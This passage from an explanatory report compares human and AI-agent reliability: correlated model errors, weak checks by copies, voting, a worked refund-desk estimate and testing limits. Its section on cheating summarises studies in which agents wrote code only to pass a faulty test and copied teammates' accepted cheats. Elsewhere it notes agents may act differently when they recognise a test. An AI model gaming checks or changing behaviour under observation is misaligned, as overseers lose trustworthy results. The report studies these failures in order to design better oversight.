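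Yang and Park estimated that the degree of dependence between consecutive actions by student operators on a nuclear simulator ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. This evidence is weak because each value depends on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. They also set k at 0.001, although the students failed one of the actions in a third of the trials. Such a low k makes any joint failure look like strong dependence. Still, researchers can use the formula to put measurements of agents on the same scale.

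### Common-cause failure

Engineers often install two or three copies of a component so that another can take over if one fails. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several copies at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

An experiment on N-version programming tested whether people's errors have common causes too. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority result. A wrong majority is very unlikely if the programs fail independently. If the 27 programs in the experiment had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. More than one failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed together.

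About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. The students had been told not to discuss the work, and programs from both universities shared faults, so copying and a common teacher are unlikely explanations. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone.

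Dependence varied widely between pairs of programs. Of the 162 pairs that combined a program from each university, 126 never failed on the same test. In another pair, one program failed 323 tests and the other failed all of those too. Dependence between people working separately on one task can therefore range from zero to complete, and a manager who pairs two of them at random has a good chance of getting a useful check.

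According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a partial replication by Hatton with a different task also found that the programs did not fail independently. Hatton later showed that using several versions could still make a system more reliable. A check can be useful without being independent, but an analyst who assumes independence will overestimate how much it helps.

### When different models give the same wrong answer

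Models from different companies resemble Knight and Leveson's students more than copies of one model do, because their developers trained them separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

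Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points in cases where Kim and colleagues could identify the architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so two leading models may be less independent of each other than two mediocre ones. A Google model and a model from a different company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

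However, random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who fail an exam question also tend to choose the same ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair of models with how other models answered the same questions. Across 38 models and ten groups of benchmarks, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

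Tieman and Markou collected models' answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a pun or a title, and judged how similar two models were by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their answers together. This similarity in how the text was put together weakly predicted shared failure, while similarity in meaning did not. A company could use such a test to choose a model to check another's work without knowing how either was trained.

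The official answers may also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models were marked wrong on 160 of about 12,000 questions, and on one of those 160 they all gave the same answer. This could be a shared error, or the models could be right and the answer key wrong. Faulty keys would make models' errors look more alike than they are.

### Measurements of copies

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared repeated answers from the same model. Two sizes of Qwen 3 answered each question eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. The table shows how often two wrong answers to the same question matched.

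| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | 61–65% | 74–77% |
| Multiple choice, ten options | 59–60% | 75–77% |
| 500 mathematics problems | 30–38% | 49–51% |
| Harder competition problems (AIME) | 10–14% | 19–26% |

Reasoning made the models' remaining errors more alike but much rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. These effects roughly cancelled out in a majority vote among the eight answers. On the mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors for models both with and without reasoning. If a model were wrong 5% of the time and its errors were independent, voting among eight answers would leave almost no errors.

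*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) has the most direct measurement of two copies. One agent, running Mistral Small, worked on a task and handed it to a second agent. A fixed program that used no model then scored each agent's work against a set of rules. The second agent was another copy, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from a different company, with 6,000 runs for each. The last column gives the degree of dependence, calculated from the counts with Yang and Park's formula, using the second agent's overall failure rate as k.

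| Second agent | Its failure rate | Failed when the first agent failed | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 37% | 92% | 87% |
| Smaller model, same company | 51% | 97% | 94% |
| Model from another company | 37% | 87% | 80% |

Two copies therefore fall between THERP's high and complete levels of dependence. The smaller model appears even more dependent, but mainly because it was weaker and failed nearly everything the first agent failed, plus a good deal more. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the odds ratio, which accounts for differences in overall failure rates. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. The ratio was about 780 for two copies, 130 for the two models from one company and 110 for models from different companies. Changing the model weakened the dependence in all three arrangements they tested, but changing the company as well made no consistent further difference.

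The first agent handed its work to the second, so it could have passed some errors along. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents typically accept a flawed input that a human colleague might question. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also had copies do the same tasks without seeing each other's work. The overlap they report implies that one copy still failed about 91% of the tasks that the other failed, so passing errors along can't be the main explanation.

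Much of the dependence probably came from the tasks. If some were too hard for any model of this kind, two agents would fail them together whether or not they shared weights, just as the students did on the harder parts of their program. The 80% figure for models from different companies suggests that task difficulty had the larger effect and that sharing a model added to it. THERP's levels are meant for a specific task under specific conditions, so a measurement that mixes easy and hard tasks will show more dependence. The agents also failed almost 40% of the time, and nobody has shown that dependence is as high for an agent that errs once in 100 tasks. The cause matters less to a company that wants a second check, because the second copy would have missed about nine failures in ten either way.

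### A thousand operators and a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 operators each process one invoice a day, with a 1% error rate. If their errors are independent, they will average ten errors a day in total, and most days will have between 4 and 17. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an agent do the same work without error, except on one day in 100, when a new invoice format makes every copy misread the amount. They also average ten errors a day, but all 1,000 errors happen on the same day.

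The two workforces have the same average error rate, so a risk calculation based on it would treat them as equal. A company could probably reverse ten wrong payments, but 1,000 on the same morning might leave it unable to pay its staff.

Testing can miss the problem. A 90-day trial of the copies has about a 40% chance (0.99 to the power of 90) of never including the new format. In that case, the company would see 90,000 payments without an error. If it treated them as independent, it would conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 0.003%, when the true average is 1%.

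Real copies will usually lie somewhere between these extremes. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two workers, n the number of workers and p the error rate, the variance of the daily number of errors is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 1,000 workers and no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3 errors. A correlation of 0.01, which is too small to notice between two workers, raises it to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32.

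Operators are not fully independent either, since a misprint in a shared procedure could mislead all of them. But some would probably find the instruction odd and ask about it. Operators also work slowly enough for a warning to reach the others, whereas a thousand copies of a model could finish before anyone had looked at the first payment.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also fail together because one influences the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this, most of them with copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The rules forbade writing code just to pass a test, so an honest agent had to fail that test or report it. The table combines results from several experiments.

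| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats it saw, so finding the first cheat was not enough to stop others. Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may work as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same cheat much less often without the label. Even a rejected cheat also shows other agents a method, and no honest solution could show them how to pass the faulty test.

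Teams could also start cheating on their own. When agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, so the instruction was a shared cause of their cheating.

Susceptibility varied widely between models. When one accepted cheat was visible, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test each time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the version and the setting.

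Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread on only one of the two problems Vaid used. On the other, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

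People influence one another in similar ways. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. They were almost never wrong alone, but when everyone else in the group had given the same wrong answer, they repeated it about 37% of the time. In 2008, Kees Keizer and colleagues left flyers on bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground, compared with 69% when the walls had graffiti on them. A 1994 review by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that professional crews also fail to correct one another. In 31 of 37 major airline accidents involving crew error, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another.

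Dissent helped both people and agents. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to about a quarter. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. But in that experiment the system had not marked the cheat as accepted. Once it had, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An honest agent therefore has to object before the system first approves a cheat.

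The influence also wears off differently in people and agents. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%. A clerk who learns a forbidden shortcut from a colleague will probably remember it the next day, but an agent loses it when a new run starts, unless the shared record still contains it. An organisation should therefore remove rejected work from that record, although Vaid has not tested whether this would stop the spread.

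### Making a check more independent

An organisation could restore some independence among its agents by varying their prompts, models or sources of information.

Changing the prompt is the easiest option and probably the weakest. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that varied prompts don't raise the ceiling on majority voting, because the model's errors remain equally correlated. Combining several wordings did improve some of the ratings described earlier, so the benefit may depend on the task. Varying the wording should help most with errors caused by the wording and least with errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. Having a copy review an answer in a fresh context is similarly limited, since models in the earlier tests of self-correction rarely caught their own real errors, even when these appeared to be someone else's.

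Different models help more, but the gain depends on how many errors have a common cause. Engineers often estimate this with a beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of errors defeats every component at once and that the rest are independent. For three agents that each have an error rate of 1% and decide by majority vote, it gives:

| Share of errors with a common cause | Error rate of the majority |
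|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| 87% | 0.87% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even if only 10% of errors are shared, the vote is four times less reliable than it would be if errors were independent. If the 87% dependence between copies of Mistral Small applied here, voting would remove only about an eighth of the errors.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, used this kind of model for a system that reads the official hazard statements for chemicals from images of web pages. They had three different models read the pages for nine substances, ten times each. On the substances with more than one statement, GPT-5 mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 70. The majority vote was wrong once in 70. Voting protected the system against its weakest model. Choosing the best model would have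 worked at least as well, but voting doesn't require knowing beforehand which model that is.

The software that combines the answers can fail too. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini. Voting also cannot correct an error that occurs before the agents receive their input. For example, if an earlier step retrieves the page for the wrong chemical, three accurate agents will agree on the wrong hazards.

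A checker that uses different information is therefore often better than one that uses a different model. For invoices, an ordinary program could compare the account number with the supplier's record and reject any invoice for more than the order amount. It would miss problems that nobody had written a rule for, but a misleading sentence in the invoice would not affect it.

Models are also questionable judges of other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same error itself. A company that uses one model to estimate another's error rate may therefore get a figure that is too low, especially if both come from the same developer.

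A person may be the most independent checker available. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who finds 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI system that finds 70%. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 6% of the hazards (0.2 × 0.3). People and models do share some errors, as the soup question showed, so the actual figure would probably be higher. It would rise further if the researcher saw the AI's list first and stopped looking, so the two should search separately before they compare results.

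An analyst can measure the dependence of any such pair with the formula from Yang and Park. Suppose an agent and its checker each have an error rate of 1%. Collecting 50 of the agent's errors would take about 5,000 invoices with known correct payments. If the checker misses 20 of the 50, its conditional error probability is 0.4 and the degree of dependence is about 39%, between moderate and high. The invoices should come from many suppliers and months, because 50 errors with the same cause would be weak evidence of how often the checker misses errors with other causes.

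No such measurement can rule out a trigger that has not yet appeared. The company can limit the damage by having the copies process 20 invoices and checking those payments against the bank's records before releasing the other 980.

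## One task analysed for an operator and for an agent

A travel company's refund desk shows how the parts of the calculation combine. A customer asks for a refund on a cancelled booking. A clerk or an agent checks the customer's identity, finds the booking, works out the amount and passes the refund to a reviewer, who either approves it or holds it for a manager. The analyst wants to find the probability that the company pays the wrong person, refunds the wrong booking or pays the wrong amount.

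The company, its test results and the analyst's judgements are invented. The figures illustrate the method and don't show whether clerks or agents are better at handling refunds. Only the nominal values, multipliers and formulas from human reliability analysis are real.

### The clerk

The analyst uses HEART for the nominal values and multipliers. HEART has no formulas for recovery or dependence, so the analyst takes those from the methods described earlier.

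The clerk is slightly short of time and often has to answer the phone. The analyst rates the time shortage at 10% of HEART's worst case, which doubles the error probability. Distraction is one of two conditions that Bell and Williams added to HEART. Its multiplier is at most 4, far lower than they had expected for interruptions. At a third of its worst case, distraction also doubles the error probability, so the two conditions together multiply it by 4.

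| Step | HEART task type | Nominal | With both conditions | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Following a procedure, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Find the booking | Completely familiar routine task | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Work out the amount | Routine, practised, rapid task | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.044 |
| At least one error | | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.057 |

Only an error in the amount gets credit for recovery, because the payment screen shows the refund beside the price the customer paid. This gives the clerk a second cue, but nothing similar would reveal a wrong identity or booking. The clerk has only a few minutes, so the probability of missing the cue is 0.55.

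A colleague then reviews the refund. Working independently, the colleague would miss one wrong refund in ten. But both people use the same fare table and the colleague can see the clerk's notes, so the analyst chooses moderate dependence, which raises the share missed to 23%. The final probability is 0.057 × 0.23, or about 1.3%.

In a preliminary regression, Yang and Park found that dependence between two actions was about 26 percentage points lower when the actions used different parts of the control interface. This might be a reason to have the colleague open the booking on a separate screen. However, Yang and Park studied consecutive actions by one person, and the six factors in their regression explained only 37% of the variation.

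Using HEART's ranges for the three nominal values, the result lies between 0.4% and 3.6%. If the analyst also allows for low or high dependence, the range widens to about 0.3% to 9%. HEART's description of a completely familiar task includes time to correct errors, which a hurried clerk may not have. If the analyst instead classed finding the booking as a routine, rapid task, the result would rise from 1.3% to 3.0%.

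### The agent

For the agent, the company measures the error rate instead of looking it up. It takes 2,000 past requests with known correct outcomes and runs the agent once on each, using 100 wordings based on real customers' messages. Payments go to a test account.

Several of the clerk's adjustments don't apply to the agent. The test wordings already include rushed or confusing messages, so the agent needs no separate multipliers for them. Each refund starts a new run, so nothing like tiredness carries over from the previous one. The agent also has no body clock, so it needs no adjustment for the time of day. Bell and Williams estimate that human error varies by a factor of up to 2.4 over the day, from its lowest at about four in the afternoon to its highest at about three in the morning. Applying the full factor to the clerk would raise the result from 1.3% to 3.1%.

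Recovery also needs no separate step. If the agent notices a wrong amount and corrects it before submitting the refund, the run counts as a success in the test. Multiplying the measured rate by a recovery factor would count the same corrections twice.

The analyst has to add the length of the run to the analysis. Most requests concern one booking and take a few steps, but a fifth involve several bookings or a long conversation. The reviewer is another copy of the same model and receives the request, the booking and the proposed refund.

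| Requests (invented data) | Runs | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,600 | 32 (2.0%) | 22 (1.4%) |
| Long | 400 | 28 (7.0%) | 20 (5.0%) |
| All | 2,000 | 60 (3.0%) | 42 (2.1%) |

The copy missed 42 of the agent's 60 errors, or 70%. When the company gave it clerks' wrong refunds, it missed 10%, the same share the human colleague would miss working independently. With 10% as the baseline, the degree of dependence is 67%, which falls between THERP's high and complete levels.

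| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds before review | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Share the reviewer misses | 23% | 70% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Range | 0.3% to 9% | 1.4% to 2.8% |

In this example, the agent makes about half as many errors as the clerk, but the company pays more wrong refunds with the agent because its reviewer is worse at catching errors. The estimates are too uncertain to tell which arrangement is safer, since the clerk's range includes the agent's entirely.

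The two ranges also cover different sources of uncertainty. The clerk's range comes from published ranges and the analyst's uncertainty about dependence. The agent's range is a 95% interval for chance variation between runs and between wordings. It leaves out any difference between the test and real use, which is partly why it is narrower.

### The assumption that matters most

An NRC procedure for THERP ends the calculation with a sensitivity analysis if the case warrants one. Here the analyst changes one assumption about the agent at a time.

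| Assumption | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|
| As measured | 2.1% |
| The reviewer misses 10% of errors, as if independent | 0.3% |
| The reviewer misses 23%, as the clerk's colleague does | 0.7% |
| The reviewer misses every error | 3.0% |
| Half the requests are long, not a fifth | 3.2% |
| The wording is two standard deviations worse than average | 4.9% |

Treating the copy as an independent reviewer changes the result most, by a factor of seven. This assumption is also easy to make by accident. A company might test the agent and the reviewer separately, find error rates of 3% and 10%, and multiply them. The product would be far too low even though both measurements were correct.

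Going by the table, the rate would fall to 0.7% if the clerk's colleague reviewed the agent's refunds and dependence stayed moderate. The company would need to measure that dependence too, because people may trust an agent's neat explanation more than a colleague's notes.

### HIP-LLM

Software engineers have their own way of estimating failure probabilities, which doesn't treat the system as an operator. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models. The paper's method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under specified conditions of use.

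Those conditions include the operational profile, the mix of tasks expected in use. At the refund desk, the profile is 80% short requests and 20% long ones. If a storm cancels hundreds of flights and families call about several bookings at once, the share of long requests might rise to half. The agent's rate of wrong refunds would then rise from 2.1% to 3.2%, even though the agent had not changed.

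HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a hierarchy of domains, such as coding and reading comprehension, and subdomains, such as basic programming and data science within coding. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain and weights it by the subdomain's share of the operational profile. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but the method treats domains as independent.

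This sharing helps when data are scarce. In simplified form, the estimate for one type of task is:

estimated error rate = (errors + m × s) ÷ (runs + s)

Here m is the error rate that the analyst expects before testing, and s is the weight given to that expectation, measured in runs. Suppose the company has tested only ten group bookings, all without error. If results for other refunds suggest a rate of 3%, with a weight of 50 runs, the estimate is (0 + 1.5) ÷ 60, or 2.5%, which is more believable than zero. HIP-LLM treats m and s as uncertain too, and estimates them using results from all the subdomains in the domain.

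What the analyst believed before testing can still influence the answer, and two analysts may reasonably disagree. HIP-LLM therefore uses a set of prior beliefs and reports the range of results, which shows how much the answer still depends on opinion. Suppose one manager expects 1% of refunds to be wrong after review and another expects 5%, and each belief is given as much weight as 200 runs. After 100 runs with two errors, their estimates would be 1.3% and 4.0%. After the full 2,000 runs with 42 errors, they would be 2.0% and 2.4%.

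Converting beliefs into numbers requires care. In an example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90% chooses ranges for two parameters, but some combinations within those ranges imply an expected rate of only 67%.

HIP-LLM also converts the success rate into the chance of a series of successes in a row. If 2.1% of refunds are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct refunds in a row is 0.979 to the power of 100, or about 12%. A manager may find this figure easier to act on than the error rate.

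### The experiments with HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using two sets of coding problems and two of reading questions. They had no records of real use, so they based the operational profile on dataset size, which gave the reading questions 85% of the weight. Sonnet 4.5 was the most reliable. The expected success rate on the next task was between 80% and 87% for all four models, but it fell quickly for longer series of tasks.

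They then varied the profile within reading comprehension. Sonnet 4.5 had similar scores on the two tests, 90% and 84%, so the mix made little difference. GPT-4o scored 91% on one and 55% on the other, so its failure probability would rise from about 13% to 41% as the harder test's share of the profile rose from 10% to 90%. The principle is sound, but the 55% is doubtful because results for the same test elsewhere in the paper place GPT-4o ahead of two models that scored above 80%.

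A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% provided a direct test of accuracy. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior beliefs. A much simpler model that treated each subdomain separately gave 57.8%. HIP-LLM was therefore no more accurate than the simpler model in this test, but it did show how much the estimate depended on the prior beliefs. The results for 19,000 tasks are harder to use because, for two of the three profiles, the central estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals, which should be impossible.

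In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of a set of coding problems when only its first attempt counted, and 49.4% when any of three attempts could succeed. A refund desk needs to count a failed first attempt as a failure, even if a later attempt would succeed.

Compared with the methods for human operators, HIP-LLM defines the mix of work more explicitly, combines prior beliefs with test results by a fixed rule, and lets an analyst update the estimate as data arrive. With HEART, the analyst has to handle all of this separately.

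The method, however, has nothing like performance shaping factors. An analyst can make long requests a subdomain and learn that they fail more often, but cannot use the method to predict the effect of a new condition. It also has no term for weaknesses shared by the agent and its reviewer, which were the most important part of the refund calculation.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also exclude agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools, and assume that each task starts in a fresh session. They examined the effect of keeping a model's history by asking 300 reading questions in one conversation, but then assumed that the success rate would rise from 91.5% to 94% or more. In most of the experiments described earlier, long contexts made models worse. A refund agent that starts each request in a new run and keeps no memory comes closer to meeting the fresh-session assumption,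 provided the analyst treats the whole refund as one task.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Both the refund example and HIP-LLM rely on agents being easy to test repeatedly. The company can give an agent the same request 50 times, then another 50 times with only the customer's tone changed. A clerk would remember the request after the first few attempts.

Skilled people also make too few errors for small studies to measure. Yang and Park had data from 36 professional operators and 36 students, but used only the students' errors because the professionals rarely made any on the simplified simulator.

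Rare failures are a problem for agents too. If an agent has an error probability p, the chance of no errors in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error probability that is still plausible after a perfect test:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, an analyst who sees no errors in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the error probability is below about 1%. If one error occurs, the analyst needs over 50% more runs to support the same claim.

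| Error probability to rule out | Runs with no errors | Runs with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Whether 30,000 runs are practical depends on the error. A program can generate valid and invalid identity details and score the results, but a person may have to work out the correct refund for an unusual fare. The runs also have to differ enough to count as independent, which 30,000 small variations on 100 requests do not. Each new model version needs its own test because it may have regressions.

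Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone could not establish the extremely low failure rates that people wanted from some safety-critical software. The same arithmetic applies to agents. Most tests that need a person to check the answers cannot establish a rate as low as the one in a million that Bye gives for nuclear process control.

Suppose an agent errs once in 100 runs and each of two reviewers misses one error in 100. Multiplying these rates, which modest tests can estimate, gives one undetected error in a million runs, but only if the failures are independent. Nuclear analysts distrust such calculations even for human crews, and often set a minimum for the joint probability of several errors because their methods may miss a cause of dependence.

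### When the test differs from use

A large test on past requests can give a precise failure rate that differs from the rate in actual use. Past requests don't reflect next year's fare rules, and they include only those that reached the refund desk. Fraud is a particular problem for the identity check. If one wording in 1,000 gets past the agent, the average failure rate over ordinary customers is 0.1%, but a fraudster who finds that wording will use it every time. To test for deliberate attacks, the company needs people who try to break the check, and they will produce a list of weaknesses more than a probability.

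An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Invented customers often have tidy stories and implausible booking numbers, and a model has probably read many examples of test data. The measured error rate will be too low if the model takes more care when a request looks like a test, and too high if it treats the exercise as harmless and cuts corners. In Anthropic's security incidents, Claude made a related mistake by treating real systems as part of an exercise. People also behave differently when they are observed, and a crew in a simulator knows that an accident is probably coming.

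The company can reduce this problem by running the agent on live requests, with real messages and bookings, while clerks continue to make the payments. It then compares the agent's proposed refunds with the clerks'. Someone has to find out who was right when they differ, and the company should also check a sample of the matching refunds, because the agent and the clerk may have made the same error. If the agent's error rate is clearly higher than in the earlier test on similar requests, the test was misleading, whether or not the agent had recognised it as a test.

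Expert judgement is therefore still needed, but for different decisions. The clerk's analyst used it to choose task types, proportions and a dependence level, whereas the agent's analyst needs it to choose which situations to test, estimate how common they will be and identify which errors would do serious harm. For example, an experienced refund clerk might know that the usual identity check fails when a customer asks for money on behalf of a relative who has died. Neither 2,000 runs nor 2 million will provide evidence about how the agent handles such requests if the test doesn't include any.
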